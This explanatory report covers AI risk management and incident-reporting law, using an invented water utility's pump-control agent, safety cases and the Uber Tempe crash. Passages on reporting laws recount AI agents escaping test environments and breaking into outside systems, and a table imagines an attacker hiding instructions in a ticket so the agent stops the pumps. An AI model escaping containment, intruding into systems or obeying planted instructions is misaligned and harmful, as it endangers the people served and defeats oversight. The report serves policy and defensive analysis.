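|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps records of | Requests received and the exact model version | The agents' inputs, notes and commands, and the limiter's answers | Pump states, pressures and the operators' actions |
| Tells the others about | Model changes, before they happen, and known faults | New releases, and every event that could have endangered the hospital | Any change in how operators approve settings |
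| Does during a failure | Restores its service | Has an engineer on call to find the cause | Switches to the script or to manual control |

The operator must be able to switch to the script without permission from the company. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to preserve evidence or a manager who hopes the problem will pass could use up the four hours. A large model supplier may also refuse to negotiate its standard contract with a small company. In that case, the small company has to rely more on its own records and daily tests, and should tell the utility which promises it could not get from the supplier. Any legal duties to report an incident apply in addition to the contract.

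### What NIST is preparing

NIST is working on a profile, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. The profile will help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to suppliers. It will address deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same result), explainability, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system under stress loses some functions without failing completely.

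A language model would have trouble meeting the first of these requirements because its answers can vary from run to run. The limiter and the script can meet it, which is another reason to leave the safety decisions to them. One of the note's examples, an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors, resembles the pump agent.

NIST has not yet published a draft of the profile, but it is revising related documents. On 9 December 2026, it released a draft of the second version of the general framework. gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the old structure, pays more attention to AI agents, and is open for comments until 8 February. NIST's draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) expands its introduction to include water and wastewater systems. The AI framework is voluntary, as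 is the guidance from CISA and its partners, who acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office systems. The company therefore cannot argue that its pump agent meets an official standard.

### What a safety case adds

These practices may produce only separate test results, contracts and drill reports. A safety case connects these documents in an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted them.

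Lee and colleagues describe a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. One part of the case for stage C could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not cause the hospital's tank to fall below its reserve. |
| Argument | The limiter blocks any command that would do so. If the agent fails while the pump is off, the script restarts the pump. If the script fails too, staff can start the pump by hand in time. |
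| Evidence | Test results for the limiter and the script, and a night drill that took 95 minutes |
| Open doubt | The limiter and the script both rely on the same float switch. |

The limiter and the script may each pass their own tests, so people could easily miss the shared float switch until somebody writes the argument down. A second float switch would remove the doubt. The utility's engineers can also challenge a written argument more easily than a folder of documents, because they can see which step they disagree with.

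Lee and colleagues propose continuously updating an AI system's safety case with results from tests and monitoring, because AI doesn't fit the assumption in traditional safety cases that a system's design stays the same until its engineers change it. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, its behaviour varies with the prompt, and its supplier may replace it. Evaluators also often lack a correct answer to compare its output with, so they have to argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces.

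The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked how long it would remain valid. The case rested on what the model could not do, while DeepMind was working to make its models more capable. The reviewers recommended stating in advance which observations would invalidate such a case. For stage C, these could include a new model version, a count of 180 or lower in the daily test, a failed night drill, or a new hospital wing that empties the tank faster. If any of these occurs, the agent should go back to advising until the company has repaired the argument.

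### Do AI safety cases start too late?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for the most advanced models. Most of them justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. A safety case should likewise begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. If a developer writes it only at the end, it can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

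The criticised researchers had partly anticipated this. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on release decisions but noted that their framework could also help decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system, and Hilton and colleagues included steps during development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges all three but finds their treatment not detailed enough. It also rejects Hilton and colleagues' implication that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable models. More capable models can do more harm, so their developers arguably need to be more careful.

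Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection: he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The two criticisms overlap, because a safety case that starts early is largely a plan for which evidence to collect.

The criticism is right about the parts the water company designs itself. The company decided to give two agents separate control of the same pumps long before any release, and testing the finished pump agent alone might never have revealed the danger. But the company cannot examine how its supplier trained the language model, so its safety case has to assume that the model will sometimes choose a dangerous setting, and show that the limiter, the script and the operators can keep the hospital supplied when it does.

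## When incidents must be reported outside the company

At stage C, the invented company's engineers phone the utility when the pump agent fails. They may also have to report the failure to a government. In December 2026 none of the main AI laws would require the company itself to report, because it trains no large model and the European Union (EU) has postponed its rules for systems like the pump agent until December 2027. The utility and the model's supplier have their own reporting duties, and some of the deadlines are shorter than the time the company took to investigate its Sunday near miss.

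### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make. Here they are applied to NASA's confidential aviation reports and to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems:

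| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation reports | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments | Aviation staff, to an agency that cannot punish them | The system's developer, to a national authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and rights |
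| How far the event went | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly events short of an accident | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the authority |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | NASA shares the lessons | Investigation and corrective action |

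The near miss of 14 October illustrates the four options for how far an event went. Instructions that ignored station names were a hazard. They led to a situation when the agent received tickets from two stations that each have a Pump 3. The merged line in the summary was a near miss. If the repair had been cancelled and the pump had then failed, that would have been harm. A law that covers only harm would have required a report only if the pump had failed.

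Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people report less when a report can lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for industry staff and another that lets citizens prompt an audit. The EU has combined the two goals in Article 73 of its AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance, lists the article's purposes as early warning, accountability, corrective measures and transparency. If Wei and Heim are right, the authorities will get the reports the law requires but learn less from them than they hoped.

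Several organisations often hold information about the same incident, so most of the nine industries collect reports from more than one group. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of staff. Those who report pesticide incidents include farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and most state governments, because the harm can appear far from the field.

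Extra reporting channels help even when the main one works well. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7%. If only developers could report, people like the shift supervisor who phoned the water company could not contribute.

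### Four laws compared

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The law most likely to apply to an American water utility is the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which is not about AI.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 |
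|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of high-risk systems, whatever their size; developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the largest models, also above 10²⁶ operations | Organisations in 16 sectors that exceed the small-business limit, and some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals |
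| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some deception of the developer by its model | Essentially the same as in California | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments |
| Deadline | High-risk systems: 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure. Models: "without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
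| Who receives the report | National authorities; for models, the EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | DIGIT, a new state office | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Status in December 2026 | Rules for models in force; rules for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | In force | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Awaiting the final rule |

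The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a rough guide to the model's abilities and doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model. In California, developers above the threshold must report incidents whatever their revenue, but heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, begin only at $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, so they can apply to a very small company.

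The EU's omnibus law, Regulation 2026/1744, set the dates for high-risk systems. It was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original rules were due to apply (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Stand-alone systems got another 16 months, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it expanded the AI Office's role in enforcing the Act.

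CIRCIA has moved more slowly. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Poireault (2026) in *US* quotes an estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

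These deadlines generally start when somebody learns of the incident, not when it happens. CIRCIA's 72 hours, for example, begin once an organisation reasonably believes that an incident occurred. Anthropic's false murder tip harmed nobody and probably fell outside all four laws. Anthropic called the police nine days after it found the tip. If the laws had applied, that call would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner.

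### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report, allowed METR to investigate and informed the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly required a company to report such an event.

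The state laws would not have helped much. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the incident caused none. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the standard so far. New York and Illinois will introduce a shorter deadline of 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition. Once in force, CIRCIA would place any duty to report on Hugging Face as the victim, although OpenAI knew far more about what its models had done.

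The EU's rules come closest to covering the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether even this incident was reportable, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the harm to property was arguably not serious. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

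A future case could easily be harder to fit into the definition. If an agent broke into a company's network and left without taking or damaging anything, its developer could argue that no serious harm had occurred, even though the loss of control would be the same. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts internal tests beyond its reach.

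The AI Office has not accepted that view. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Fischer and Presta call this step an investigation. But on 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the formal probes had not yet opened and could open that month. The probes could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

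Without a clear duty to report, companies have decided for themselves when to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

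### The White House's demand for disclosure

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and remedy such incidents, calling this a national security obligation. The statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report.

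The task force issued its demand before it had a procedure for receiving reports. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. These define a control incident and a near miss but don't require anyone to report either.

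*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning is not a law, and a court would ask which statute a company had broken by not reporting an incident. The companies' wider accord with the White House was still nonbinding in December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Large AI companies may comply anyway because they have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A small company that has never dealt with the task force has little reason to comply and might not know which office to call.

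### Disputes over what to report

#### Confirmed harm or near misses

The AI laws in the table mostly apply after harm has occurred. Hoefer argues that near misses can show which safeguards repeatedly almost fail, and cites a recommendation by GovAI, a think tank, to include them. But if there are between 3 and 300 near misses for each harmful event, as Barach and Small estimated, compulsory reporting could overwhelm a small office and lead companies to define "near miss" narrowly. Aviation requires reports of accidents but collects most near misses through voluntary, confidential channels. This seems the better model for AI too, at least until regulators agree on what a near miss is.

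#### Single events or patterns

Laws that assess each incident separately can miss small harms that add up. Suppose the company sells its ticket summariser to 40 utilities, and once a month at each utility the summariser omits an open fault, which delays the repair. No single delay would be serious enough to report, but there would be 480 a year. Each utility would see only twelve, so only the company could notice the pattern. A rule for such cases would have to require developers to report regular totals as well as individual events.

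#### Frontier developers or everyone

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to thresholds based on training compute because these don't account for what an agent can do. They would instead consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because when people run an open model on their own computers, its developer can't see what goes wrong.

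The water company example supports their case. The company would be exempt in California and New York even if its agent controlled the pumps for a million people, while the supplier of its language model would be covered but might never hear about a drained tank. Still, requiring everyone to report would create a lot of work. Many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope and less work, and a five-person company has nobody to spare for long forms. The EU selects systems by their use, which exempts most small companies but includes those whose products can do serious harm.

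#### Candour or legal liability

In a candid report, a company explains what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. CIRCIA therefore exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars the government from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. But Frank Balonis, a security officer at the software company Kiteworks, told Poireault that these protections don't cover the underlying incident or answers a company gives under subpoena.

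The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure managers, but it doesn't promise that an authority will ignore the facts in the report.

Other people want companies to face more liability. The main US law against computer intrusion requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to get when an AI agent acts on its own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

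The US government has sent mixed signals about AI liability. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so its account needs confirmation.

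The law can encourage candid reports and still hold companies liable for their conduct if it bars anyone from using a timely report against the company that filed it. People harmed by the company could still sue and prove their case with other evidence. A penalty for late or missing reports would then give the company a reason to report even when it expects a lawsuit.

### What the water company would have to report

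If the utility is in the EU, the pump agent will probably count as a high-risk system from December 2027. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, and a component can qualify if its failure endangers people's health. An authority would be unlikely to agree if the company argued that its agent only saves electricity and that the limiter, which contains no AI, keeps people safe, because the company's own hazard analysis connects bad pump settings with contaminated water and a hospital without water.

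As the system's developer, the company would then have the main duty to report. The utility would have to tell the company immediately if it had reason to think the agent endangered people. Utilities that are public authorities would also have to report directly, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*. This guide comes from a minor website, so the utility should check its interpretation with a lawyer.

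In the United States, the company would be too small to be covered under CIRCIA's general size test. The utility would probably be covered, since the 2024 proposal includes water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. But the law defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardises a system or its data "without lawful authority". The utility authorised the pump agent to control the pumps, so a mistake by the agent may not qualify, however much damage it does.

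| Event at stage C | EU, from December 2027 | United States, if the final CIRCIA rule follows the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter stops the agent from draining the hospital's tank | No compulsory report, because no harm occurred | No compulsory report |
| The agent leaves a district without water for six hours, but nobody is hurt | Unclear: the disruption may be serious, but refilling the tank reverses it | Doubtful, because the agent had permission to control the pumps |
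| The agent's settings let in contaminated water, and people become seriously ill | The company reports within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody dies | Doubtful under CIRCIA, but drinking-water rules give the utility 24 hours to warn customers |
| An attacker hides instructions in a ticket and uses the agent to stop the pumps | The utility probably owes an early warning within 24 hours under the cybersecurity directive NIS2; the company also reports if serious harm results | The utility reports to CISA within 72 hours |

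The second row is unclear because the EU's rule for infrastructure requires a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. The third row shows that an older drinking water law can require action much sooner than an AI law.

One event can also require several reports. The AI Act's reporting duty adds to those in data-protection and cybersecurity law, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), although the Commission wants to avoid double reporting. American utilities may have to report the same cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The contract between the company and the utility should therefore state who sends each report.

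The EU's two-day deadline would be the hardest for the company to meet. If a bad setting ruined the main pumps and an engineer noticed at 09:00 on Monday, the report would be due by 09:00 on Wednesday. After the Sunday near miss, the company was still looking for the cause on Wednesday and released the fix on Thursday. At that pace, it would have to report before it understood what had happened. The Act allows a developer to send an incomplete first report and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

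The company must then investigate without destroying the evidence. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, warns against changes that could compromise a later evaluation. Returning the pumps to the ten-line script preserves the evidence because it leaves the agent unchanged. Correcting the agent's notes or instructions would alter the evidence, so the engineers should first save a complete copy of the faulty version and inform the authority.

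The company should also tell its model supplier about the incident, because the supplier may have to report it to the AI Office but cannot monitor the pumps itself. The company should keep the event logs for at least two years, because the draft CIRCIA rule would require the utility to preserve its records of a reported incident for that long, and some of the most important records will be on the company's machines.

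## Should formal process come early or late?

The reporting laws leave the invented company free to decide how much process to adopt at stage A, when its agent only summarises tickets. It could require a signed approval for every release from the first week, or wait until people depend on the product.

Engineers who favour starting formal process early argue that late fixes cost more, that early design choices determine later hazards, that a young company's habits persist, and that development itself can harm outsiders. Those who would wait answer that the design will change, that five people can coordinate by talking, that process takes time away from learning, and that paperwork can give false confidence.

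### Do late fixes cost more?

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a software problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. Changing one sentence in the requirements can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. Boehm had published the best-known cost curves in 1981, using data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. Boehm and Basili added "often" in 2001 because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1.

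*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the same rise in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The only significant rise was for mistakes made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit tests as in a requirements review.

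Menzies and colleagues also traced citations for the older claim, and nearly all led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. Of the nine sources listed in one published table, only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Yet in a small survey, professional developers agreed with the claim about requirements errors more than with any of ten other rules of software engineering.

The size of the rise matters a lot to a small company. Suppose a formal review takes 80 hours, or two engineers working for a week, and each fault it catches takes one hour to fix at that point.

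| Cost of a late fix compared with an early one | Hours saved per fault | Faults the review must catch to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 (large systems, after delivery) | 99 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 (small, noncritical systems, after delivery) | 4 | 20 |
| 3 to 1 (steepest median rise in the 171 projects, before delivery) | 2 | 40 |

A three-step ticket summariser may not have 20 faults for a review to find. Both sets of figures also predate AI agents that write code. If these agents make rewriting easier, late fixes would take even less effort.

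But the 171 projects don't show that a team can do without process, because all of them used the Team Software Process, a method from the institute where two of the four researchers worked. Developers reviewed their own work against personal checklists, colleagues then inspected it, and a coach checked the records. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they wrote any code. Tracking, weekly meetings and planning take up about 10% of a developer's time under this method, or half a person's time in a company of five. Menzies and colleagues compared early and late fixes only within disciplined projects, since they had no data from undisciplined ones.

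Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes may still be much more expensive in complex systems or those that need high assurance. Their data also end at delivery and ignore how severe each defect was. Repair time is a poor measure of the harm from a late discovery when the product can hurt someone. The company fixed the merged tickets within a day, and the fix would have taken just as long if the planner had cancelled the repair and the pump had failed. Repair costs are a weak reason to start formal process early for the summariser, and they hardly matter for the pump agent, because a hospital losing its water is far worse than engineers spending extra hours on a fix.

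### Choices that are hard to reverse

Boehm and Basili estimated that projects spent 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework. They blamed hasty requirements and designs that cover only the normal case, because adding unusual cases later breaks the whole structure. A good structure confines most fixes to small parts of the program, which reduces the cost of late changes even in large critical systems.

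The water company makes a choice of this kind in its first week, when an engineer decides how the agent will reach the ticket database. Choosing to send every tool call through one small program might take an hour's discussion at stage A, and the company can later put the limiter in that program. If a dozen pieces of code each call the database directly instead, somebody will have to find and change all of them before the agent can safely control a pump.

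Five people summarising tickets cannot foresee most of the hazards of pump control, which is a reason to delay formal process. An STPA of the pumps at stage A would describe an agent that nobody has designed yet. But the company can choose a single route for tool calls at that stage without knowing which tools will come later.

Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction in military projects. Changing the basic design of an aircraft carrier may cost too much once construction has begun, so that design should be worked out thoroughly in advance. The software for its lifts and radar displays can change freely as long as the interfaces stay well defined.

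A team's earliest choice is what to build. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method in which outside experts interview everyone involved with an AI system, from managers to users, and grade both how the team worked and what it produced. They tried the interviews on a private firm's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The firm's leaders had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The labelling tool did badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

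Kim and colleagues concluded that assurance should ideally follow every stage of development. When resources are short, they thought it might be most valuable early, and they would concentrate it on the point when a team decides which problem to solve. The evidence for this is thin. Both trials were retrospective reviews of existing systems, so nobody tested an early review. The document tool wasted money but, as far as the study shows, hurt nobody. The researchers also interviewed only six experts, recruited through their own contacts and referrals.

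Still, each interview took only an hour or two, and the company could have interviewed the shift supervisor before writing any code.

### Do a young company's habits persist?

Engineers who have released whatever they liked for three years may resist required sign-offs and outside review. The best-known evidence on early habits concerns employment rather than safety. In 1994, James Baron and Michael Hannan at Stanford began studying young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders what would keep employees at the firm, how they chose people, and how they planned to control the work. Some founders relied on colleagues to keep each other in line, and others on professional norms, formal procedures or direct supervision.

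*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan) examined how the founders' models shaped later personnel management at 100 of the firms. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared the founder's model with that of a later chief executive at 156 firms and found that the two were of the same type at 60% of them. Firms that changed their model failed at three times the rate of those that kept it, after adjustment for differences such as industry and revenue. Hiring an outsider as chief executive did not appreciably change the failure rate. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) had already found that changing the model made more employees leave.

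Supporters of early process can read this as a warning against adding formality later, but the same project also gives a reason not to start with it. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that firms run through formal procedures or close oversight failed most often, although those models work better once a company grows. The 2006 analysis is less clear, because only eight founders had started with a bureaucratic model and their firms did not fail significantly more often than those with the most common model.

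The threefold difference is uncertain too, because it is based on 28 failures. Rigoglioso notes that firms sometimes tightened their controls under pressure from investors during a financial crunch. A shortage of money could therefore have caused both the tighter controls and the failures. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue and venture capital, but investors may have seen trouble that those figures didn't show.

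Applying these results to safety requires a further inference. Hannan and colleagues studied founders' basic assumptions because they expected changing those to be more disruptive than changing particular practices. Signing off on each release is a practice, so the water company's engineers can probably get used to it later if they already expect colleagues to challenge their work. A form won't help if they take every challenge as an insult. The five people should agree in their first week that any of them may stop a release, and they can add the form when they need it.

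They should also expect some resistance when they introduce one. The Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* reports that only 6.6% of the firms in the Stanford study had the formal personnel management of a typical company. Engineers loathed formal management because it added costs and slowed decisions.

### A test drive that killed a pedestrian

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.

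The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the human operator at that point. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked up about one second before impact.

The software was still in development, so Uber had to expect mistakes. The NTSB concluded that the danger from such a system depends on the safeguards around it, and Uber had removed two of them. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

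Uber and Volvo switched off the braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber nevertheless made the Volvo system available while its own software was driving.

The crash is strong evidence that a product can kill someone while it is still being tested. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. A team therefore can't assume that an unreleased product is harmless.

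The crash is weaker evidence that more written process would have helped. Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. But it did have written rules. It banned phone use at the wheel, required drug tests after accidents and filmed its operators.

Uber managers rarely reviewed the videos of operators. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times. Uber also did not require a drug test after the crash.

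A second person in the car would probably have protected the pedestrian better than a longer rulebook. The NTSB still wanted more formal process as well as better supervision. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, and it recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. Such a system makes someone responsible for assessing what protection is lost when the company removes a safeguard.

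### What a team gains by waiting

A team building something new will discard much of its first design. Boehm and Basili point out that the requirements for interactive software often become clear only when people try a prototype, and that teams shouldn't count useful changes as avoidable defects. If the water company writes a full safety file for its first summariser, it may have to rewrite the file a month later because the planner wants a map instead of a list. But some rules, such as "The agent may read tickets but not change them", apply through any redesign.

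Conversation can replace some documents in a small team, as Cockburn argued, but it leaves out everyone who isn't in the room. The five engineers couldn't have learned from each other that pump numbers repeat, because only people at the utility knew. What was said also becomes harder to recover when staff leave. The housing tool that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues studied had gone through three versions of its team, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Writing one dated sentence about each hard-to-reverse decision is enough to prevent most of this loss.

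Process also takes time that a young team could spend learning what its customers need. Boehm and Basili give a rough price. In data from 161 projects, highly dependable software cost about 50% more per instruction to develop than undependable software. Maintenance narrows the gap, because undependable software costs about 50% more to maintain than to develop, while dependable software costs about 15% less. With typical weights of 30% for development and 70% for maintenance, the two come out almost equal:

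$$\text{undependable: } 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.35$$

$$\text{dependable: } 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times (1.5 \times 0.85) \approx 1.34$$

A prototype discarded after six weeks never reaches maintenance, so the extra 50% saves nothing later. A pump agent that runs for ten years can repay the investment, even without counting the harm it avoids. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for software that is short-lived and can do little damage.

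### Paperwork and false confidence

Safety clutter is safety work that does not improve safety, such as a form that nobody reads. Besides wasting time, it can convince a manager that somebody has dealt with a danger. At the Copenhagen hospital, for example, anyone who read only the surgical checklist records would have seen little reason to intervene. Uber's phone ban could have reassured its managers in the same way. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues worry that organisations could use even outside assurance as "performative compliance", and suggest that publishing the reports might discourage this.

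People can be overconfident without any paperwork, though. Boehm and Basili cite a 1987 experiment in which 44% of the 27 spreadsheets built by experienced users contained significant errors, although their makers felt sure they were accurate. Peer review catches a median of about 60% of software defects, with results ranging from 31% to 93%. An informal review can therefore correct some of this overconfidence, but signing off without a review does not.

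The company can often recognise clutter by asking what anyone would do differently if an answer on the form changed. If the answer to "Who can switch the agent off?" is "nobody", the engineers will postpone the release. But if a risk score rises from 14 to 17 and nobody acts differently, calculating it is probably a waste of time.

### Start rough and revise

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a middle course in which the companies that build the most advanced AI introduce rough safety practices early, find out what goes wrong and improve the practices, as they do with their products.

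Karnofsky compares AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk partly because they concentrate on a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. The possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer, and some concern systems that don't exist yet. Mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Karnofsky considers it unrealistic to stop AI development for that long, so if companies wait for mature risk management before they adopt any practices, they will build powerful systems with none.

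Some companies had already begun this way. Google DeepMind called its first safety framework "exploratory", OpenAI labelled its version "Beta", and Anthropic described its policy as a "current best guess". Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in such documents and more on how often the companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. The early record was modest by that test, as Karnofsky acknowledged in December 2024 that few public revisions had appeared. Karnofsky also discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which would benefit if critics were more patient about rigour.

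Revision works well when mistakes do little harm and are found quickly. At stage A, a bad summary leads to a phone call the same morning, and the company can improve its checklist by lunchtime. Revision works less well for rare and severe failures. The company could revise its pump rules ten times without encountering a frozen valve. Uber improved its software after a pedestrian had died. Fortune reports that the company told investigators the new version would have recognised the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

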